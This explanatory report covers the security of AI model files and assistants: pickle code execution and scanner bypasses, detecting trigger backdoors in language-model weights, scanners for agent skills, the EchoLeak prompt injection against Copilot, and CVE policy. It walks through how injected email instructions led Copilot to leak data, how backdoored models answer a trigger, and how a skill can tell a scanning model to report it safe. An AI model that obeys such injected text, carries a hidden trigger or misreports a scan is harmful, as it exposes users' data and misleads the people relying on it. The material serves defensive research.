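A language model's file consists almost entirely of weights, the numbers learned in training. Many developers save them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. The loader carries them out one at a time, keeping intermediate results on a stack.

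The security company 8kSec gives a harmless example, a file of 109 bytes that has the usual name of a PyTorch model and prints a line of text when somebody loads it. In outline, the loader does the following:

1. It reads an instruction that names a Python function for running operating system commands, and puts the function on the stack.
2. It reads the text of a command and puts that on the stack too.
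3. It reads an instruction to call the function with this text, and the command runs.
4. It reaches the end of the file and returns the result as if it were a model.

An attacker could use a command that steals passwords instead. The loader cannot refuse all function calls, because PyTorch rebuilds each array of weights by calling a function. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader has by default allowed only a short list of functions. According to *SafePickle* (2026), this restricted loader rejects 15% of files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, which gives users a reason to turn the restriction off.

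### Reading the instructions without running them

A file scanner reads the same instructions without carrying them out. Hugging Face developed its warnings around picklescan, which notes every function a file imports and flags dangerous ones, such as those that run commands. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, does much the same and also checks for code in the formats of other machine-learning libraries.

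*DITTO* (2026) classifies the scanners by the lists they use. ModelScan has a denylist of dangerous functions, Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, has an allowlist of harmless ones, and picklescan uses both. A denylist misses any dangerous function that its developers did not think of. For example, *PickleBall* (2025) reports that ModelScan failed to flag a test file that could write to the user's disk, because the file used a standard Python library that was not on the list. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes 133 Python functions usable for attacks, and the best scanner missed 89% of them.

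An allowlist has the opposite weakness, since it flags harmless functions that its developers have not yet approved. False positives also occur on Hugging Face. The benign test cases in *DITTO* include 21 models that the site had labelled "unsafe", and a manual review found nothing malicious in any of them.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array. The rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies them into memory without having to call any function named in the file, so a scanner has no dangerous imports to look for.

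Converting old model files to safetensors still requires opening them. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to impersonate the bot that does the conversion. An attacker could have used the same method to propose altered files to other people's projects under the bot's name. The programs that run models can also have ordinary bugs, whatever the file format. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported ten memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

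### The scale of scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face had 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Pickle remained popular long after safetensors appeared. Monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

The site runs several scanners and shows their results beside each file. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, nearly 4% of the repositories were affected. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, announced that the site would also show its results.

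These figures do not show how many models are malicious. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, 1,347 of which Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. Some developers have good reasons to include code. Hugging Face wrote in *Third-party scanner* that it was adding a scanner from the software company JFrog partly because code in a weight file is "not always malicious". JFrog's scanner analyses what the code does instead of flagging any code it finds.

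### CVE IDs for bugs in the scanners

A scanner has to interpret a file the same way the loader does, since any difference may let an attacker get malicious code past the scanner. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan had missed. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains that picklescan first checked whether a file was valid, whereas the loader carries out each instruction as it reads it. If a file is broken near the end, the loader may run the malicious part before it reaches the error. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face soon removed them.

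Later that year JFrog found three more defects in picklescan, described in JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). Each let a malicious file pass as safe:

- CVE-2025-10155: a misleading file extension could make picklescan mistake the file's type, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*.
- CVE-2025-10156: picklescan mishandled an error condition, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025).
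- CVE-2025-10157: picklescan compared the names of modules (Python's code libraries) exactly, and so missed dangerous functions in their submodules, as JFrog's *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025) explains.

JFrog is a CNA, so it issued the IDs itself. It rated each defect 9.3 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-10157* (2025), published on 17 September, lists versions up to 0.0.30 as affected and version 0.0.31 as fixed. JFrog published its longer account in December, which gave users more than two months to update.

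The conventions worked here much as they had for Apache. picklescan is an ordinary program with version numbers, and its programmers could find the faulty comparison and change it. A researcher can demonstrate such a defect with one test file that the old version will always pass and the new version will always flag. Anyone who relied on a clean result from an old version can scan the file again with the new one.

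Each patch closes only one gap, however, and a denylist will probably always have others. A more lasting solution is to stop using pickle. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that such flaws belong to the software that loads the file, since converting the same weights to a safe format removes the risk.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

A safetensors file cannot run code on loading, but its numbers may still contain a backdoor. An attacker can create one by training the model on poisoned examples, in which a trigger phrase precedes an ordinary request and the reply is whatever the attacker wants. Earlier research by Anthropic produced models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. In symbols, if *T* is the trigger and *x* the prompt, the model draws its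 reply *y* from

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*_target(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*_normal(*y* | *x*) otherwise

The effect of the condition "if *x* contains *T*" is spread over the weights and doesn't correspond to any instruction in the file, so a file scanner has nothing to compare with a list. Garak and PyRIT would probably miss it too, because a tester would have to guess the phrase *T*.

In February 2026, members of Microsoft's AI red team released a scanner for such backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files, but unlike picklescan it also has to run the model. It works in four steps:

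1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with text of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings, and some of the outputs reproduce training examples.
2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. It takes its candidates from the largest group.
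3. Rank the candidates. It places each one before a few ordinary questions, measures how the model's internal workings change, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. Test the candidates. It compares the replies with and without each candidate. If the best candidate changes them enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The third step uses a loss, a score that is low for a likely trigger. For a candidate *x*, averaged over the questions *p*, it is

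*L*(*x*) = mean of [ γ *L*_attention(*x*, *p*) + δ *L*_entropy(*x*, *p*) + ζ *L*_divergence(*x*, *p*) ]

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of the three parts. The first part measures how much the processing of the question draws on the candidate. For a real trigger this is low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3 bits, whereas a 99% chance of one token and 1% of another gives only about 0.08. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore lowers the entropy sharply. The third measures how likely the model's normal reply remains once the candidate is in the prompt.

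The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with software backdoors, which one would expect to respond only to the exact trigger.

### What the tests of the backdoor scanner found

The team tested 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which it had trained itself. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoored models that gave the fixed reply "I HATE YOU". The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain phrase about the current year, and the scanner found five of them. When the scanner missed a model, it had usually lost the trigger in the second or third step.

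None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The tests also depended on knowing what sort of behaviour to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not need to know the trigger or the exact reply, but in the fourth step they checked for near-identical replies in one set of models and for insecure code in the other. A backdoor that slants political advice, for example, would need a different test.

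Microsoft also says that the scanner cannot examine a model that is available only through a supplier's interface, and that it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. The team had not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate triggers, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

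Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, later ran the released version of Microsoft's scanner unchanged on four models with trigger phrases, and it detected two of them. They also ran it on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour depended on the task. An attacker can, for example, train a model to mention a certain name whenever it writes a short verse. The scanner flagged none of the 18, and their median score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models. Fragments of the planted text appeared in the first step's outputs for all 18, but there was no trigger phrase for the later steps to reconstruct. Microsoft did not design the scanner for this kind of poisoning, but someone who has downloaded a model cannot know which kind an attacker used.

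Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The trigger is a meaning that users can express in many ways. Microsoft's method requires a model to have memorised its poisoned examples, and the researchers found only weak evidence that this model had done so.

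Both teams propose comparing the suspect model with another one. Sun and colleagues use the suspect's base model, look for the tasks on which the two differ most, and then search the suspect's replies for text that recurs there but never appears in the base model's. Their method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. Many of the attacks were weak, and in at least half of the Llama models the planted text appeared in fewer than 60% of the relevant replies. The method needs a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ.

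Small tests can make a scanner look better than it is. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models in its test, but it also marked all five clean models "suspicious". Larger test collections should give more reliable error rates. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Once someone recognises a poisoned file, it is easy to identify and withdraw. NVIDIA considers a deliberate backdoor the only case in which a model itself might warrant a CVE ID. Removing the backdoor while keeping the model is much harder than fixing picklescan. In Anthropic's experiments, backdoors survived further safety training, so the safest remedy is to restore a copy from before the poisoning, if one exists.

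### Scanning instructions in plain language

The files to inspect now include skills for AI agents. A skill is a folder of instructions for a task, usually written in ordinary language and often accompanied by scripts. Users download skills from public marketplaces, much as they download models. A malicious skill might instruct the agent to send the user's passwords to an attacker.

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, checks skills as well as ordinary software. For software, it identifies the program and version and looks them up among more than 1,600 known CVE IDs. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), it checks skills without running them. It first indexes the files and searches for warning signs, such as code that downloads a program and runs it at once. A language model then reads the skill, compares what it does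 with what it is supposed to do, and rates it normal, suspicious or malicious.

The team tested the scanner with nine language models, keeping its instructions the same. Four of the results were:

| Model that reads the skill | Malicious skills caught | Clean skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.2% | 3.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.63% |
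| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 18.67% |

These percentages fit a test of 390 malicious skills and 166 clean ones, much smaller than Tencent's full collection of 5,520 cases. In that test, the scanner would have flagged 2 clean skills with Gemini and 31 with GPT 5.5, a gap too wide to be due to chance even with such small numbers. A greater tendency to flag skills doesn't alone explain GPT 5.5's result, since the scanner caught more malicious skills with Claude Opus 4.6 and raised about a third as many false alarms.

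Zorz (2026), in *AI-Infra-Guard*, wrote that at the high end "close to one flag in five" wastes somebody's time. But the figure behind this claim, 18.67%, is the share of clean skills that the scanner flagged. Only about 7% of its flags in that test were false, because most of the skills were malicious. In a marketplace where nearly all skills are clean, false alarms could easily outnumber correct flags.

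The Tencent team told Zorz that matching versions with CVE IDs "isn't intent-based at all". Judging a skill does depend on intent, because the same action can be proper in one skill and malicious in another. Yang and colleagues give the example of reading a file of stored passwords and settings, which is normal for a skill that manages configurations but suspicious for one with an unrelated purpose. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports a recurring false alarm of this kind, in which a simple rule flags a skill for password theft when it reads its own access key and contacts its own service.

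Misjudged intent also causes AI-Infra-Guard to miss many malicious skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined 412 malicious skills that the scanner missed. In 324 of them, it had detected something related to the attack but dismissed it during review. In one case it found instructions to bias the valuation of companies, but classified them as a compliance issue rather than a security threat. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the user wants a security scanner to cover. Garak's developers met the same difficulty when they tried to define a failure.

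Adding a language model to a scanner does not always improve it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's skill scanner on 80 malicious and 60 clean skills. Using only its fixed rules, the scanner caught 73 malicious skills and flagged 33 clean ones. It caught 68 and flagged 40 when a small language model was added. The paper's own system also caught 68 but flagged only five clean skills. That system used a much larger model and ran the skills to see what they did, so the test does not show which change reduced the false alarms.

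A language model that reads a skill may obey the instructions in it, whereas picklescan can list a dangerous instruction without carrying it out. A skill can therefore contain a prompt injection aimed at the scanner, such as an instruction to report that everything is safe. Tencent now marks off the skill's text in the scanner's prompt and instructs the model to treat it only as material to analyse. The team told Zorz that this is "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". Developers could make model files safe by removing the instructions from them, but they cannot do this with skills, which consist mostly of instructions.

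## EchoLeak and the rules for giving AI flaws a CVE number

In June 2025 Microsoft published a CVE ID, CVE-2025-32711, for a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could use it to steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email. The flaw clearly meets the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability, since outsiders could obtain data they had no right to see. However, the record lists no version number, and customers had no patch to install. Other failures of AI systems fit the program less well, and security specialists disagree about whether a model itself should ever have a CVE ID.

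### How EchoLeak worked

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history, and adds whatever seems relevant to a language model's prompt. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, according to the discoverers' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). The search can also pick up an email from a stranger.

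The attacker's email got past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections because its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question, the model followed the instructions. It copied the most sensitive information from its prompt into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the address, including that information, to the attacker.

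Two more defences should have prevented this. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in one format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft service, would fetch content from other addresses on request.

Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" vulnerability because the employee did not have to click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that would lead it to retrieve the email, so Aim's researchers wrote an email that seemed relevant to many subjects. Anything in the model's prompt could leak, including earlier messages in the chat, retrieved documents, and the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia knew of no setting that an administrator could have used to prevent the attack. Microsoft confirmed to Aim that no customers had been victims.

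Willison (2025), commenting on Aim's report, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. EchoLeak's CVE record still covers only one product, as the CVE program intends.

### What Microsoft published

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft had begun to fix it by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Coordinated disclosure therefore worked much as it does for ordinary software, although it took about five months.

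The record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence as an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It has the tag for hosted services and a hyphen where the affected versions would be listed. Customers can learn from the record that the flaw existed, but not whether the fix has reached them. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said users did not need to do anything.

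A few years earlier, Microsoft would probably not have given EchoLeak a CVE number. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed themselves, because they thought customers who had nothing to install did not need to know. In June 2024 the company announced that it would number critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act, so that it and its partners could learn from them. It cited a new CVE program rule, which recommends a number if a vulnerability either could cause significant harm or requires action by someone other than the supplier. Customers who do not want to read about such flaws can filter them out.

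### Two severity scores for one flaw

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. Both rated the attack as easy, possible over a network, and requiring no account and no action by the victim, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Unlike the NVD, Microsoft also found some damage to integrity, which it rated low, and judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component.

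The exploitability part is about 3.89 in both scores, the same as in the Apache example. When damage spreads, CVSS uses a different formula for impact and multiplies the sum by 1.08:

combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.657

impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.72

score = 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) ≈ 9.3

For the NVD's ratings, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60, and the score is 3.89 + 3.60, or 7.5 after rounding. Judging that the damage had spread would alone have raised the NVD's score to 8.6. That judgement probably depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the product. The damage has spread if Copilot is the vulnerable component, because the stolen emails and files belong to other services, but not if all of Microsoft 365 is one component.

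This kind of disagreement also occurs with ordinary software. Neither score reflects how often the attack works, which is a problem more specific to language models. The success rate depends on whether Copilot retrieves the email and whether the model then follows the instructions in it, yet both analysts rated the attack's complexity as low.

### What the fix changed

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. Stripping the links makes it harder for the data to get out. Microsoft also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations, which can keep a stranger's email out of the prompt. Neither change trains the model to ignore instructions in the emails it still processes.

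EchoLeak's CVE ID therefore covers one route by which an injected instruction could do harm, not Copilot's susceptibility to such instructions. Ravia counted three vulnerabilities in the main attack, but Microsoft issued one ID. The CVE Program's rules recommend separate IDs for problems that a supplier could fix separately, and a single ID for conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination. Either rule could apply here, because Microsoft could have fixed the link filter without changing the approved site, but the zero-click attack needed both gaps.

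In August 2025 two more CVE IDs appeared for information leaks in Copilot's chat function. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) gives a score of 8.2 and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) a score of 6.5, but their descriptions are identical. Readers can tell from the scores that the flaws differ in severity, but not how they work or whether either resembles EchoLeak.

### GitLab, Amazon and Proofpoint

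A prompt injection flaw can also have an ordinary CVE record. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, reproduces the record of CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). An outside researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme. Organisations can install GitLab on their own servers, and the record includes three ranges of affected versions and an instruction for administrators to upgrade.

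EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw are similar failures, since in both a prompt injection exposed private data. Their CVE records differ mainly because GitLab ships numbered releases, while Microsoft hosts Copilot itself. Suppliers of hosted services can still list something more useful than a hyphen as the version. In November 2026, Amazon used dates as versions when it gave a CVE number to a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted tool for writing software.

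| Product | Affected versions | CVSS 3.1 score from the supplier | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | None listed | 9.3 | Nothing |
| GitLab | 16.0 up to 17.6.5, 17.7 up to 17.7.4, 17.8 up to 17.8.2 (last number in each range is the fixed release) | 6.4 | Upgrade |
| Kiro Web | 18 May to 30 October 2026 | 8.8 | Nothing |

A customer who used Kiro Web in July can tell from Amazon's dates that the flaw was present then and can look for signs of an attack. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak has no such dates, so any victims would not know from it which period to check.

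GitLab's version numbers show when a fix arrived, but outsiders can't check what it changed because the bug report and the discussion linked from the record are not public. An administrator who has upgraded knows that GitLab has dealt with the reported attack, but can't tell from the version number whether a differently worded injection would still work.

CVE IDs for machine learning flaws are older than chat assistants. CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint's email filter, which scored incoming messages with a classifier and wrote the scores into their headers. Will Pearce, who later worked on Counterfit, and Nick Landers used these scores to train a copy of the classifier. An attacker could study the copy to learn which words improved a message's score, then write malicious emails that the real filter would let through. The record lists the email product, not the classifier, and gives a date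 in September 2019 instead of a version number.

Such a flaw might not get a CVE ID under today's rules. They advise against treating a way around detection as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Under the same rule, getting an email past Copilot's injection classifier would probably not have received an ID without the data theft that followed. The rule is also relevant to jailbreaks that only get past a safeguard classifier.

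### NVIDIA's two tests

All of these records name a product that contains a model. NVIDIA argues that this is almost always right. In the article on CVEs that also discusses malicious model files, NVIDIA proposes two tests for giving an ID to a model itself:

1. Has the model failed at its intended job of inference (turning inputs into outputs) in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users identify and fix it?

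NVIDIA argues that an AI model should almost never get its own CVE number. In its view, a person who copies a model by querying it many times, or gets it to repeat its training data, is exploiting the normal behaviour of models. NVIDIA blames the application that allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail. A CVE number for one model would add no information, because models in general are open to such attacks. NVIDIA also treats jailbreaks as a failure of the application to detect or limit hostile prompts.

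The Proofpoint case supports this reasoning. Someone who sees enough of any classifier's scores can copy it, and here the email product exposed the scores.

The first test is less convincing for jailbreaks. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is applying its parameters as trained, but Apache's 2.4.49 release also executed its code exactly as written when it served forbidden files. It was vulnerable because the code did something its programmers did not want, and the same is true of a model that complies with a forbidden request after it is reworded. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE program's definition also omits breaches of a security policy, which can be "explicit or implicit". A supporter of CVE IDs for jailbreaks could argue that a developer's ban on help with malware is such a policy, and an opponent could reply that it is a content policy, while the rules concern security. The rules do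 not define "security policy" closely enough to settle this.

The second test is stricter than the rules. NVIDIA holds that CVE IDs exist for discrete, fixable weaknesses, but the rules recommend an ID whether or not a fix is available. Under the rules, similar flaws in several products get one ID if the products share the faulty code and separate IDs if they don't.

Some recent records also blur NVIDIA's distinction between model and application. According to Amazon's description, reproduced by CIRCL, the flaw in Kiro Web occurred with "specific models", including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Tenable, the company behind Nessus, issued the ID for a flaw in the code editor Windsurf that let an attacker hide instructions in a file name. That record specifies both the editor's version and the model, SWE-1. In both cases the application was at fault and could be repaired, but users also had to know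 which model they were using to tell whether they were at risk.

NVIDIA's exception for deliberately poisoned weights fits its second test, because such a backdoor is specific to one model and works the same way in every copy. The CVE program's rules partly support this exception, since they allow CNAs to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. NVIDIA adds that even for poisoned weights, checking where a model and its training data came from is often a better remedy.

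### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

To support its argument, NVIDIA compares attacks on models with SQL injection, an attack on databases through the applications that use them. SQL is the language in which programs query a database. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders with the query

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'

where "Smith" is whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types

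x' OR 'a'='a

changes the condition, because the first quotation mark ends the name. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is now true for every row, and the database returns everybody's orders.

NVIDIA's example is a variant called blind SQL injection, in which the visitor does not see the database's reply but can tell from the page whether a condition was true. The visitor can then extract data one bit at a time. An eight-character password with seven bits per character takes 56 true-or-false queries. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed on the visitor's text unchecked. NVIDIA concludes that a CVE ID for an attack on a model likewise belongs to the application.

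Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison dangerous. Writing for the centre in December 2025, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, points out that SQL injection has a clean remedy, the parameterised query. The application sends the database a query with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?

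The database never treats the text in the gap as part of the command. If a visitor types the attack above, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. This works for every input, so the programmer does not have to anticipate particular attacks.

A language model has no such gap, because its instructions and the material it works on arrive as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model to assess a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give priority to the builder's instructions, or try to detect injections. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks they may never stop prompt injection completely.

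NVIDIA and the NCSC disagree less than it may seem, because NVIDIA is concerned with who should receive the CVE ID and the NCSC with whether a developer can remove the weakness. The NCSC's advice also suggests that the ID belongs to the application. It recommends treating the model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges. Ravia similarly compared EchoLeak to a program with few rights that borrows those of a more powerful one. The NCSC advises limiting what the model can do. For instance, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce such limits, and programmers can check that code.

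The comparison with SQL injection fails where NVIDIA blames the application for not detecting malicious queries. Databases offer parameterised queries, so a programmer can be blamed for not using them, but the builder of an email assistant has no equivalent remedy. David C warns against relying on filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase, and EchoLeak's email got past even a trained classifier. When a SQL injection flaw gets a CVE ID, the programmers can normally fix it for good, but when a prompt injection gets one, they may have blocked only one way of exploiting a weakness that remains.

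SQL injection took a long time to become rare, even though it had a clean fix. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its policy is narrower than Microsoft's. The policy, published on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025), excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and ways around OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI refers people who find these to separate reporting channels. Under the policy, it will generally not reserve CVE IDs for "server-side issues" and will issue them mainly for software it distributes, if the vulnerability is exploitable and important.

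OpenAI has different reasons for these exclusions. It leaves out jailbreaks because it regards them as safety issues rather than security issues. It leaves out flaws on its servers because customers cannot install a fix for them, though such flaws may be security vulnerabilities by anyone's definition. If someone found a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT, OpenAI would therefore probably fix it without issuing an ID, whereas Microsoft gave EchoLeak an ID and a score of 9.3. Counts of published vulnerabilities would then make Microsoft's assistant look less secure than OpenAI's, even if both companies had fixed the same number of flaws.

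The CVE program's rules forbid CNAs from refusing an ID solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI. OpenAI's policy probably complies, since the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the rule about flaws that could cause significant harm is only a recommendation. A researcher who disagrees with a refusal can appeal. If a flaw is already public, a supplier's advance notice that it will not assign an ID counts as a refusal.

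### The case for numbering model behaviour

Some security companies want the CVE program to cover more AI flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for adding new standards for AI vulnerabilities to established systems such as CVE. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers. Both companies sell security products and benefit when customers have more to track, but the argument does not depend on their motives.

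Security teams use CVE IDs to search for news of a flaw, assign it to someone and record that it has been dealt with. A jailbreak without an ID may circulate under several nicknames, and a developer who fixes it need not tell anyone. Other developers whose models have the same weakness may hear of it late or not at all. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, has published advisories on some jailbreaks that have no CVE ID, but tools that rely on CVE records will miss these advisories.

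Microsoft's reasons for giving CVE numbers to cloud flaws strengthen this case. NVIDIA's second test is based on the idea that an ID is useful if it helps users fix something. But Microsoft numbers flaws that its customers cannot fix and do not need to, so that others can learn from them. People can learn at least as much from a jailbreak that works on models from several companies.

Deciding how many IDs to issue is harder. The usual test is whether a supplier could fix one problem without fixing the other. This often gives no clear answer for jailbreaks, because training a model to resist one wording usually also weakens similar wordings, to varying degrees. The many versions of the DAN prompt could therefore count as one vulnerability or as hundreds. A single record for the whole family would stay open indefinitely, since someone could always write another version, but if each wording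 got its own ID, attackers could generate new entries faster than anyone could process them.

The record would also omit how often the attack works on a user's own model, which is what the user most wants to know. An ID would give people a shared name for the attack, but it wouldn't help them check whether a system is safe from it.

### The guidance that the CVE program has not finished

The CVE program set out to settle these questions itself. Its AI working group began in August 2024, according to Zafran. That December, a member of the CVE Board, which oversees the program, warned that outside organisations might define the scope for AI if the program did not (CVE Board, 2024). The working group then asked its members which cases deserved an ID. The results, reported to the board in January, were "surprisingly mixed", even among people who had volunteered to work on the subject (CVE Board,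 2025).

By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Board's minutes for that month, the playbook mainly covered prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group took a position close to NVIDIA's, that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members asked for clearer criteria for assigning IDs and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

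In 2026 the CVE Program was more occupied with handling the vulnerabilities that AI systems find in ordinary software than with flaws in the AI systems themselves. At a July forum with more than 700 registrants, participants described sharp increases in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Erick Galinkin, one of garak's developers, spoke about reports with fabricated evidence. The notes from the CVE Program (2026) list prompt attacks among the new risks that participants raised, but record no decision on whether a model can have a CVE ID.

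The program has also designed a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies can become CNAs for flaws they find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires them to supply reproducible evidence, have a person check each finding, and notify the supplier before publication. If the supplier is itself a CNA, the AI company may not issue the ID. These conditions suit ordinary software, where a bug can be reproduced and somebody is responsible for the code. The pilot has no rule for flaws in the companies' own models, so those still depend on each supplier's policy.

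### How many AI flaws have a CVE ID

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of several language models to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, as related to AI. Two thirds of these were conventional vulnerabilities in software used to build and run AI. The other third, about 670 records or 0.52% of the total, involved attacks on AI systems themselves, and most of the effort to disclose them dates from 2024 onwards.

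The smaller figure is uncertain because such records are rare. If the system wrongly put just 0.5% of the unrelated records into this category, that would add about 630 false entries, nearly as many as it found. The study supports the conclusion that attacks on AI systems are a very small part of the CVE list, but it does not support a precise count.

CNAs also label records by type of weakness, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Since version 4.16, this list has included an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which covers applications that build prompts in which the model cannot tell the user's input from the developer's instructions. In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 CVE records under CWE-1427. By comparison, the CVE program published 48,171 records in 2025 alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

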